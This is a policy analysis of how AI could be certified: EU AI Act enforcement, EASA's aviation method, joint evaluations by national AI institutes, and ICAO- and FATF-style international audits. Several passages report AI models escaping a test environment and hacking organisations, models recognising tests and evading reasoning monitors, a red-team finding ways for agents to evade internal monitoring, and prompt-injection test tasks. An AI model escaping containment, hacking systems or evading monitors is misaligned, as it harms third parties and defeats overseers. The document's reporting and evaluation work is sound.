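The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission and tries to keep national practice consistent. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, and the board agreed to elect a chair for two years, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. Unlike the JAA, the board does not send teams to visit national authorities.

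A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose systemic risk. National authorities can also call on the panel, but they may have to pay the experts' fees.

The Act also requires the Commission to designate one or more EU testing facilities, called "Union AI testing support structures", to test systems and give authorities technical advice. They could help small countries the most, because an authority with no laboratory would have somewhere to send a suspicious system. Together with the panel, they are the closest equivalent to EASA's pool of inspectors, since they let national authorities draw on shared expertise while keeping their own legal powers.

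### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

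On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents providers before the EU, so he saw the requests from the companies' side. He calls the office's approach before August very cooperative.

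By October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The doubt arises because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November the Commission sent further questions about the number of incidents, their effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

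In early December the EU was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that formal investigations could open that month. Four months is not long for a regulator with new powers, and EU enforcement normally moves from questions to follow-up questions and then possibly to proceedings. But the most serious known incidents happened in a part of development that the law may not cover.

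Requiring a certificate before a model's release would have left the same gap, because the harm occurred before there was a finished product to certify. Certifying the developer's safety procedures could have covered this case, because an auditor can examine how a company isolates its test systems even if it never releases the model.

### How EASA certifies AI

An aircraft that contains AI does not need a certificate under the AI Act. Aviation is one of the sectors that the Act mostly leaves to their own laws, so EASA examines AI in an aircraft design as part of ordinary design certification. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, and the omnibus extended this duty to more parts of the aviation law.

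In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains why ordinary software methods are not enough. Engineers can usually trace the behaviour of conventional software to written requirements, but the behaviour of a machine-learning system depends on its training data. Nobody can describe that behaviour fully in advance, and it may change when conditions or data change.

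EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

- Level 0 automates the collection and analysis of information, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps people analyse information or decide.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions itself, under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The evidence EASA asks for depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. The applicant first defines what the system is for and the conditions in which it will operate. It then has to show that the training data represent those conditions, that the system performs reliably within them, and that someone will notice if its performance declines in service. The human role must also be realistic, because EASA does not consider it enough to put a person "in the loop". An AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no separate approval if people independently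 check all its output.

On 10 November 2025 EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness based on this approach, in NPA 2025-07. The specifications address the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and human oversight. EASA's broader guidance covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and the agency proposed a further version of it in June 2026.

In aviation, EASA is writing the technical requirements for AI itself, while most other sectors have to wait for private standards committees. Like EASA's aircraft design codes, these requirements can bind manufacturers in practice without new legislation. EASA could write them because it already had certification staff, a procedure and applicants, and had been publishing its thinking on AI since before the AI Act became law.

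The method does not transfer easily to general-purpose models. A system that helps pilots detect other aircraft has a defined task and operating conditions, so an engineer can check whether the tests covered them. But nobody can list the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose chatbot. EASA tells other regulators that it does not expect them to copy its approach unchanged.

### Which powers have moved

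| Power | General-purpose models | Other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | EU law and Commission guidance, with a code of practice | EU law, with technical detail from private standards bodies |
| Issuing certificates | Nobody | Mostly notified bodies, where a certificate is required at all |
| Inspecting national authorities | Not needed, as the Commission supervises providers directly | No equivalent of EASA's regular inspections |
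| Punishing non-compliance | The Commission | National authorities, or the AI Office for the systems it supervises |

The EU has centralised powers over AI in almost the opposite order from aviation, where EASA can refuse a certificate but cannot impose a fine. The Commission can impose fines relating to general-purpose AI models, but it does not certify them.

The AI Office could receive such wide powers partly because it belongs to the Commission, so the Meroni doctrine's limits on separate agencies do not apply to it. The drawback is that a political institution makes the decisions about a model's safety. The New York Times found that the commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI rules, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Under a certification system, the commissioners would also decide whether to approve an American company's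 main product.

In 2024, Novelli and colleagues compared keeping AI tasks inside the Commission, giving them to an agency, and dividing them between the two, and preferred dividing them. An agency could make technical decisions under less political pressure, but only within the Meroni limits on delegated powers.

The strongest argument for moving more of this work to EU level is the need to check developers' claims. In a letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society organisations, with MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties on model developers rest on the companies' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, among other things. A central body would also avoid having 27 authorities ask the same few leading developers for the same information. And a country that has not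 yet named a contact point is unlikely to have a team able to test a frontier model.

The case against more centralisation is stronger for ordinary high-risk systems than for frontier models. Novelli and colleagues note that banking regulators, for example, have years of experience supervising lenders' use of statistical models. Moving that work to Brussels would mean recruiting the same expertise a second time. For frontier models, the objection is mainly that it is too early. The AI Office has 71 people in its two enforcement units, and a certificate with no agreed pass mark could give false reassurance.

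It makes more sense to centralise testing before certification, because laboratories and staff who can check developers' claims would be useful whether or not the EU later adopts certificates. If it does, it could first extend the arrangement for biometric systems, under which notified bodies work on the Commission's behalf. That would require notified bodies that understand frontier models, but not a new agency.

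## Could national AI institutes rely on each other's test results?

EASA could start certifying aircraft with a few staff because national engineers did the technical work and their authorities had already inspected one another. An international AI certifier would probably turn to the national AI institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of these institutes, whose members have published three joint testing exercises. The exercises give some idea of whether one institute could accept another's results instead of repeating the tests.

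### A network without legal powers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network cannot make a company submit a model, and no member has to accept another's findings. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network's summary of its second testing exercise, warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

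In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the change reflected a "re-focus" of its priorities and that the UK institute had become coordinator. The UK institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name that February, and the US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In mid-2026 an American consortium on AI safety also dropped "safety" from its name, and The National (2026) reported that its new goals include AI innovation and adoption.

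The Network's new name reflects a narrower job. In 2024 its members wanted to "advance the science of AI safety globally". They now want internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. Laboratories have to agree on how to measure before they can accept each other's results, and governments that disagree about AI risk can probably still agree on measurement. But a certifier also has to decide what level of a dangerous capability is unacceptable, and the Network has moved further from making that decision.

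The US also gives national reasons for its membership. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI can still run a sound test, but other governments may want to be able to check it.

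### What each institute brings

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of the three exercises and noted who designed the tests and who ran the models. The institutes differ widely on both, and in legal form.

| Member | Kind of body | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Government institute, Network coordinator in 2026 | All three |
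| Singapore | Institute that began at a university research centre | All three |
| US (CAISI) | Centre within the standards agency NIST, working on voluntary standards | First; did not take part in the third |
| Japan | Institute set up inside a government IT agency | Second |
| France (INESIA) | Grouping of existing national institutes, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI | Third |
| EU (AI Office) | Part of the European Commission, which can fine developers | Third |
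| Kenya | Institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate | None documented |

The AI Office is the only regulator in the table. The others are research and advisory bodies, and they need a company's cooperation to test a model the public cannot download.

Several members also rely on outside experts. For the third exercise, Australia used researchers from five organisations, including the national science agency, a university institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This gives a small institute access to specialists, as INESIA's structure does in France, but a foreign institute relying on the result would also be trusting those organisations.

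Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya having its own dedicated computing resources. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud to the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in any exercise, so income alone doesn't explain which countries run the models. The published records don't show whether either country chose its role.

Kenya and Canada could still accept other members' results, as some countries did with security certificates under SOG-IS. But those countries relied on a test method that laboratories had used for years.

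### One model, three laboratories

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores they measured on two public tests. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The institutes knew that both tests were probably too easy to separate the best models, but used them to compare their own testing methods.

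| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce before being cut off.

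If a certificate had required a hypothetical pass mark of 95%, the US would have approved the model. Singapore would have refused it, then approved it after correcting its own software. The UK would have refused it, although the pass mark was within its 0.6-point margin of error. These decisions would have differed even though the three institutes were testing the same model on a simple skill and their experts met every week.

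On the reading test, the American score was more than nine points higher than the British one, though no team had made a mistake. The US team spent more time refining its instructions to the model and asked it to reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

A tester's effort matters more when the test measures a dangerous capability, such as hacking, because less effort produces a lower score, which makes the model look safer. An understaffed institute could therefore become the weakest authority without meaning to be lenient.

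### Ten languages and a disagreement about copyright

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, whose results the members presented in Paris in February 2025. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

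Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A separate AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes who knew the languages graded them again. On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one tested model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

The AI judge's ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they differed on 5% or less. The judge was wrong most often when an answer opened with a warning but gave harmful information anyway. For example, one answer began with a warning that tracing a person's address from their internet connection could be illegal, then outlined how to do it.

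Human graders also applied their own countries' laws. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers according to the legal situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore count as a safety failure in one country and as harmless in another. Even if institutes agree on every technical setting, their governments still need to decide whose law applies.

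The exercise also covered cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on a set of hacking tasks and on a French test, making ten attempts at each of the French test's 13,000 prompts. This time the members had agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand, and they all used Inspect, the UK institute's free testing tool. They reported that this saved the time they had spent in the pilot working out why results differed.

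### Testing agents

In July 2025 the members published a third exercise, on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the fraud and leak tests, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so failures did no damage.

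The better model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the other in about 23%. Both rates were much lower than in the earlier exercise on conversations, although the models and tasks were different. Grading was also harder. The two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the graders best placed to catch such errors had the least control over the tools that made them.

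A low rate of harm can also be misleading. One model leaked less information in Farsi than in English, but Canada's graders concluded that this was because it was worse at using tools in Farsi and often could not finish a harmful task it had begun. The graders expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language, so a certificate based on such a result could become wrong.

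In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 puzzles with the same basic settings, then varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare results. But raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success.

Repeating a test mattered more. On one set of 79 puzzles, the two models were inconsistent on 49% and 57% of the puzzles, solving them on some of their ten attempts but not on others. A laboratory that gave each model a single attempt could have got a very different result by chance. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so requiring five attempts per task might be an easy improvement, at least for tests like these.

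Some failures came from faults in the test setup rather than from the model. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other technical faults, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. An institute that accepted a foreign result without seeing the full records could not tell such faults from a real limit on what the model can do.

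After the pilot, the members mostly divided the work. One laboratory ran the models while others translated prompts and graded answers. This resembles the JAA's joint teams and is probably the best use of scarce staff. But it gives less evidence about mutual recognition, because institutes have to repeat each other's tests independently to see whether their results match. Japan and Australia did this for one language each in the second exercise. The security agencies in SOG-IS examined another agency's competence on a real product before accepting its certificates, but no AI institute has yet done this with another.

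### What the 2026 guidance settles

The Network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance for independent testers, and nobody has to follow it. It covers tests that software grades, and includes these recommendations:

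- Testers should decide what they want to measure before they start, and define it precisely.
- They should grade every model's answers by the same criteria. They may give models different instructions if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
- They should set aside 20–30% of the questions for the final test and not look at them while refining their instructions.
- They should compare an AI judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.
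- They should keep full records, including the model version, the company that hosts it and all settings.

These rules would have prevented or exposed many of the problems in the joint exercises. The records would show, for instance, that the US put more work into its instructions for the reading test than the UK did. But the rules do not specify how much work is enough. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members listed as an open question what testers with limited time and money should prioritise.

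The document leaves out most of what a safety certificate would depend on. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave or whether it helps people do harm more effectively. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an institute could follow every recommendation and still have no agreed basis for calling a score acceptable.

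The members also haven't settled, among other things, whether testers should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm, how standardised their reports should be, and how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. They also disagree about how much to publish. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as test questions on chemical weapons or hacking.

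That exception is sensible, but it creates a problem for mutual recognition. An institute can check another's results on school maths by downloading the questions and repeating the test. To check results on the most dangerous capabilities, it would have to ask for secret material. Governments might share it with a few close allies, and the other members would have to accept the results on trust.

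The Network plans to turn to agents next. Singapore and South Korea have already followed up the third exercise with a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that both people and AI judges can disagree about whether an agent has handled data properly.

### What could a certificate say about a model?

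At most, an institute could now certify that one version of a model got a given score on a given date under listed conditions, much as an ordinary laboratory report does. Such a certificate would be useful to another institute, but buyers and the public would probably read it as a promise about the product they use.

A product may behave differently from the version that was tested because companies update their models and connect them to new tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), researchers put 401 questions from two safety and bias tests to AI models under several conditions. Turning on web search reduced accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and asking the same question three times produced inconsistent answers for up to 21% of questions. The Network also warns that different hosting companies may run the same model with materially different capabilities,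 so a certificate would have to name both the model and its host.

Certificates are also supposed to help buyers compare products. *SafetyRepro* (2026) covers three small open models on several well-known tests of safety and truthfulness. On every test, changing only the settings could change which of two models scored higher. The finding may not hold for much larger models, or where one model is far safer than another. But if two laboratories use different settings, a buyer comparing similar certified products could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between the products.

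A harder problem is that some models show signs of recognising a test. In the third joint exercise, one model created a fake identity as instructed, then remarked that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, describes more such signs than in earlier models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

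If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a laboratory can repeat the test exactly and get the same misleading result. Other institutes would confirm that result, and their agreement would look like evidence of safety. The PIP breast implant scandal involved a similar weakness, because inspectors always announced their visits. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but the Network accepts that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still a research problem.

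### Access that companies control

All the models the Network has named in its joint exercises are open, so the institutes could run them without the developers' permission. The companies that own the strongest models decide who may examine them and how closely. An outside tester who can only send questions and read the answers cannot check much of what matters for safety, such as how the model works internally or how the company uses it before release.

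Two leading companies gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

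OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements go much further than letting testers send questions to a finished model. They differ from government inspection because the evaluators are private organisations, and the companies chose them and negotiated the terms. A national institute that used their findings would be relying on someone else's contract with the developer, and might not be able to repeat the work or see what the company had removed.

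Even complete access would not be enough for certification, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. An examiner who can read every file still needs a requirement to check them against. Bank examiners have one because banking law sets how much capital a bank must hold.

### Certifying the developer instead

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the certificate covers a developer's safety procedures. Findings about procedures don't depend on how an auditor words a question to the model, and a model that recognises when it is being tested cannot easily affect those findings.

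METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) illustrates what such an audit can find. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a major form of training, when they began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training of its most capable models. The researchers did not need an agreed safety score to find this gap.

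This investigation covered one system at one company, so it doesn't show whether two teams of auditors would reach the same judgement. Institutes would need joint audits to find out, as they needed joint tests for models. A procedure certificate would still not cover the model itself, but institutes could start agreeing on procedures now, while the science of testing improves.

The small number of frontier developers makes a shared evaluator practical. If there were five such companies and each of the Network's ten members negotiated its own access, the members would need 50 agreements, and each company would have to open its systems to ten teams. A single evaluator working for all the members would need only five agreements. It could also hire specialists whom no small country could attract, and fewer people would see the companies' secrets.

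If members relied on one laboratory, its errors could go unnoticed. In the first joint exercise, Singapore discovered its mistake in the maths test because two other institutes had run the same test. A shared evaluator would need a similar check, perhaps by having a national institute repeat a sample of its tests each time. Adan and colleagues suggest giving every participant in joint testing direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. That would cost more than sending the results to Kenya or Canada, but it would give the countries that have to accept a result some ability to dispute it.

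A shared evaluator would also depend heavily on the goodwill of a few companies. If one of the five threatened to withdraw access after a critical report, the evaluator might soften its next one. A legal right of access would protect it from this pressure, but public funding would not.

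## What could give an AI certifier authority outside the EU's legal order?

EASA can issue binding certificates because its member states had already accepted that EU law applies directly, that an EU court settles disputes, and that approved products circulate in a single market. No worldwide body has any of these, so an international AI organisation could not require Brazil to accept its certificates, and no court could make India pay its fines.

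Some international bodies influence how governments regulate by examining a country's authorities against a common standard and telling others what they found. Other governments, or private firms such as banks, then decide how to treat that country. Each state keeps its legal powers but may lose business abroad if it uses them badly.

### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO, the UN aviation agency, writes international standards but doesn't license pilots or airlines. Since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise them. It had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

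1. **Selection.** ICAO plans its audits each year, based on earlier results, the amount of air traffic and the state's progress on known problems.
2. **Questions.** Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in 2022–2024. They skip any that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft.
3. **Score.** The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A state that satisfies the auditors on 420 of 600 questions gets 70%.
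4. **Correction.** The state fixes the problems and sends evidence, which ICAO checks before closing a finding.
5. **Warning.** If a government's supervision is seriously inadequate, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to all its members, which decide for themselves what to do.

ICAO borrows many of its auditors from national authorities, as EASA does. In 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 of them to use a new set of questions, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026).

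ICAO's safety audit results became public gradually. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that by mid-2008 every member had agreed to publish its results, but each chose whether to release a full report or a one-page chart. Officials in other countries could read the full confidential version. Anyone can now compare countries' scores through ICAO's *USOAP Results*. ICAO keeps its separate aviation security audits confidential because publishing the gaps could help attackers. An AI body could similarly publish its assessments of national regulators but share results on dangerous capabilities only with governments.

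ICAO's audits still depend on states' cooperation. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 audit activities and states postponed seven. But powerful states do take part. The Air Current reported that an ICAO audit of the FAA, the US regulator, had found no significant safety concerns.

### Do the audits change what governments do?

The average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% between 2014 and 2024, across 159 countries. The gains were uneven.

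| What ICAO assessed | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Monitoring of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Governments improved their rules for training and qualifying staff far more than they improved at resolving safety problems. EASA's inspectors found a similar gap between rules and practice in Europe, where authorities applied the same binding text unevenly.

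In repeat audits, a state's score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that the programme works, but there is no comparable group of unaudited countries, and states with low scores had more room to improve. The backlog of problems is also growing, as auditors identified 2,862 in 2025 and closed 985.

Two cases show that a published score can matter to a government. Nigeria's score rose from 70.2% to 91.5% after a 2023 audit, and African Pilot (2026) celebrated the result as a national achievement. In Costa Rica, reports that the country had failed an audit led to a resignation, according to Q Costa Rica (2026). The audit turned out to be unfinished, and a minister said ICAO had apologised because the information was incorrect.

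### Sanctions under other countries' laws

The strongest pressure comes from governments that control access to a large market. The US FAA, for example, assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, separately from ICAO's own audits. It rates the authority rather than individual airlines, so if the authority fails, the FAA can restrict all the country's airlines, including well-run ones. Airlines that already fly to the United States can usually continue under closer checks but can't add routes.

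In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, then restored it in September 2023 after Mexico amended its aviation law. One case is too few to tell how often a downgrade leads to reform, but Mexican airlines had an obvious reason to want their government to act. A country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States would feel much less pressure.

Other governments use ICAO's standards in similar ways. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). Each government acts under its own law, so none has to wait for a vote at ICAO.

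The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, works through banks. It has 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators check whether a country has adopted the necessary laws and whether these achieve 11 defined outcomes. Countries with weak controls can end up on a "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" list.

Although a listing doesn't itself forbid trade, banks elsewhere know that their own regulators may punish them for handling criminal money. They therefore ask more questions about payments from a listed country, take longer over them, or turn the business away. Honest exporters there pay more to move money, which gives them a reason to lobby their government for reform.

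According to FATF's own figures, cited by Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that governments adopted the rules, but weaker evidence that FATF's lists made them do it, because many states adopt its standards out of self-interest, according to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It is harder still to establish whether money laundering fell, since nobody can measure it reliably.

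Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that most international treaties failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This supports linking AI standards to market access.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Proposals for an international AI organisation predate the current generation of models. One of them, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggested starting with a forum for debate, because states would be reluctant to hand over decisions that affect national security.

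Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would avoid much of that handover by certifying a country's regulatory system and leaving firms and models to the national regulator. To qualify, a country might have to license the training of large models, the companies that train them, and big data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 specialised chips.

Certified countries would refuse to import AI, or goods made with it, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its certificate. This requirement would address a common weakness of international agreements, where each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing violators.

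The threat of exclusion works only if enough buyers take part. Suppose a country's AI developers sell €10 billion of services abroad each year at a 40% profit margin, and meeting the international standard would cost them €500 million a year (all figures are invented). If certified countries buy 30% of those exports, exclusion would cost the developers €1.2 billion a year in profit, so complying is cheaper. If certified countries buy only 10%, exclusion would cost €400 million, so staying outside is cheaper. The two costs are equal at 12.5%, so if one large market left, others might find it worthwhile to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a cascade.

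*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposal on nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards and inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept those safeguards. Belfield's International AI Agency would similarly monitor AI companies and data centres. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would stop selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries the agency found non-compliant.

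The chip agreement would need few founding members, because companies in only five places control the key steps in making these chips. Stockpiling would help an excluded country only briefly, since new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

Ho and colleagues compare four possible institutions: a scientific panel, a governance organisation, a partnership to develop and share advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. Only the governance organisation would set standards and possibly check compliance, and the paper leaves open how intrusive the checks should be. Trager and Ho each worked on both 2023 papers, so the papers are not independent endorsements of the same idea. Their co-authors included staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that such a regime would affect.

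| Model | Who makes the rules | Who inspects | Sanction | Indispensable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's members | ICAO, and some national regulators such as the FAA | Limits on flights | Large aviation markets, above all the US |
| Money laundering | FATF | FATF's evaluators | Listing, which makes banks wary | Major financial centres |
| Trager and colleagues | The new organisation, with national regulators and firms | The organisation inspects regulators, which inspect firms | Import bans and possibly chip export bans | Most large markets for AI |
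| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | The organisation | Open: self-reporting, audits of regulators or data centre inspections | Loss of access to AI or computing power, or import bans | Countries with leading developers |
| Belfield | The new agency, building on national AI institutes | The agency inspects companies and data centres | Loss of advanced chips | US, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |

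### What if a major power refuses?

The United States can restrict Mexican airlines at little cost to itself. But a country that refused American or Chinese AI would deprive its own businesses of products they use every day and might face tariffs in return. Fear of Chinese retaliation reportedly led EU governments to drop a plan to name high-risk countries in their cybersecurity law. An AI certifier might therefore enforce its standards against small countries but overlook violations by the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

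Trager and colleagues accept that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would make joining more attractive to the United States and China, but it would also give them a say in judging their own regulators.

They also argue that import and export bans could comply with world trade law, which permits restrictions to protect health or national security as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. This is a useful legal defence, but a government that wants to retaliate can also claim national security.

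Another difficulty is that inspectors might pass a company's methods to a rival state. In Trager and colleagues' design, the national regulator inspects its own companies and the international body examines only the regulator. Belfield's agency would deal more directly with companies. He notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control, and that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests limiting data centre visits to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring features.

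Belfield expects such an agency to begin with US allies and without China. Smaller clubs can decide faster, though Ho and colleagues warn that they may find it harder to enlist other countries later. A club would also have little left to threaten China with, because the United States has restricted Chinese access to advanced chips since 2022. It could only offer to relax those controls in return for inspections, which Belfield's agreement would allow.

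Governments could begin with a milder incentive than an import ban. Faveri and colleagues suggest that public bodies and other large buyers announce a preference for certified systems. Excluded companies would still complain, but a buyer's preference is less provocative than a ban, and a country can introduce it without waiting for others.

### Countries that could not pass

Countries that can't afford many inspectors would find it hardest to get their regulators certified, because finding and correcting violations takes more staff than passing a law. In ICAO's 2024 scores, West and Central Africa nearly matched Europe and the North Atlantic on basic aviation law (82.6% versus 84.5%) but scored about half as high on resolving safety problems (35.7% versus 70.5%).

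Few governments are ready for this in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as incident reporting and control of AI deployment. Certification with a demanding pass mark would exclude most of the world today, including countries whose companies only use AI that others developed.

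One remedy is to examine each country only on what it does. ICAO does this by leaving out questions that don't apply. An AI body could likewise excuse a country with no large developers or data centres from the rules on training models, and check only how it supervises the use of AI.

Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation itself monitor companies for governments that ask it to. The home country would still have to punish violations. Small countries would get expertise they could not hire, as they would from a shared evaluator for the AI institutes.

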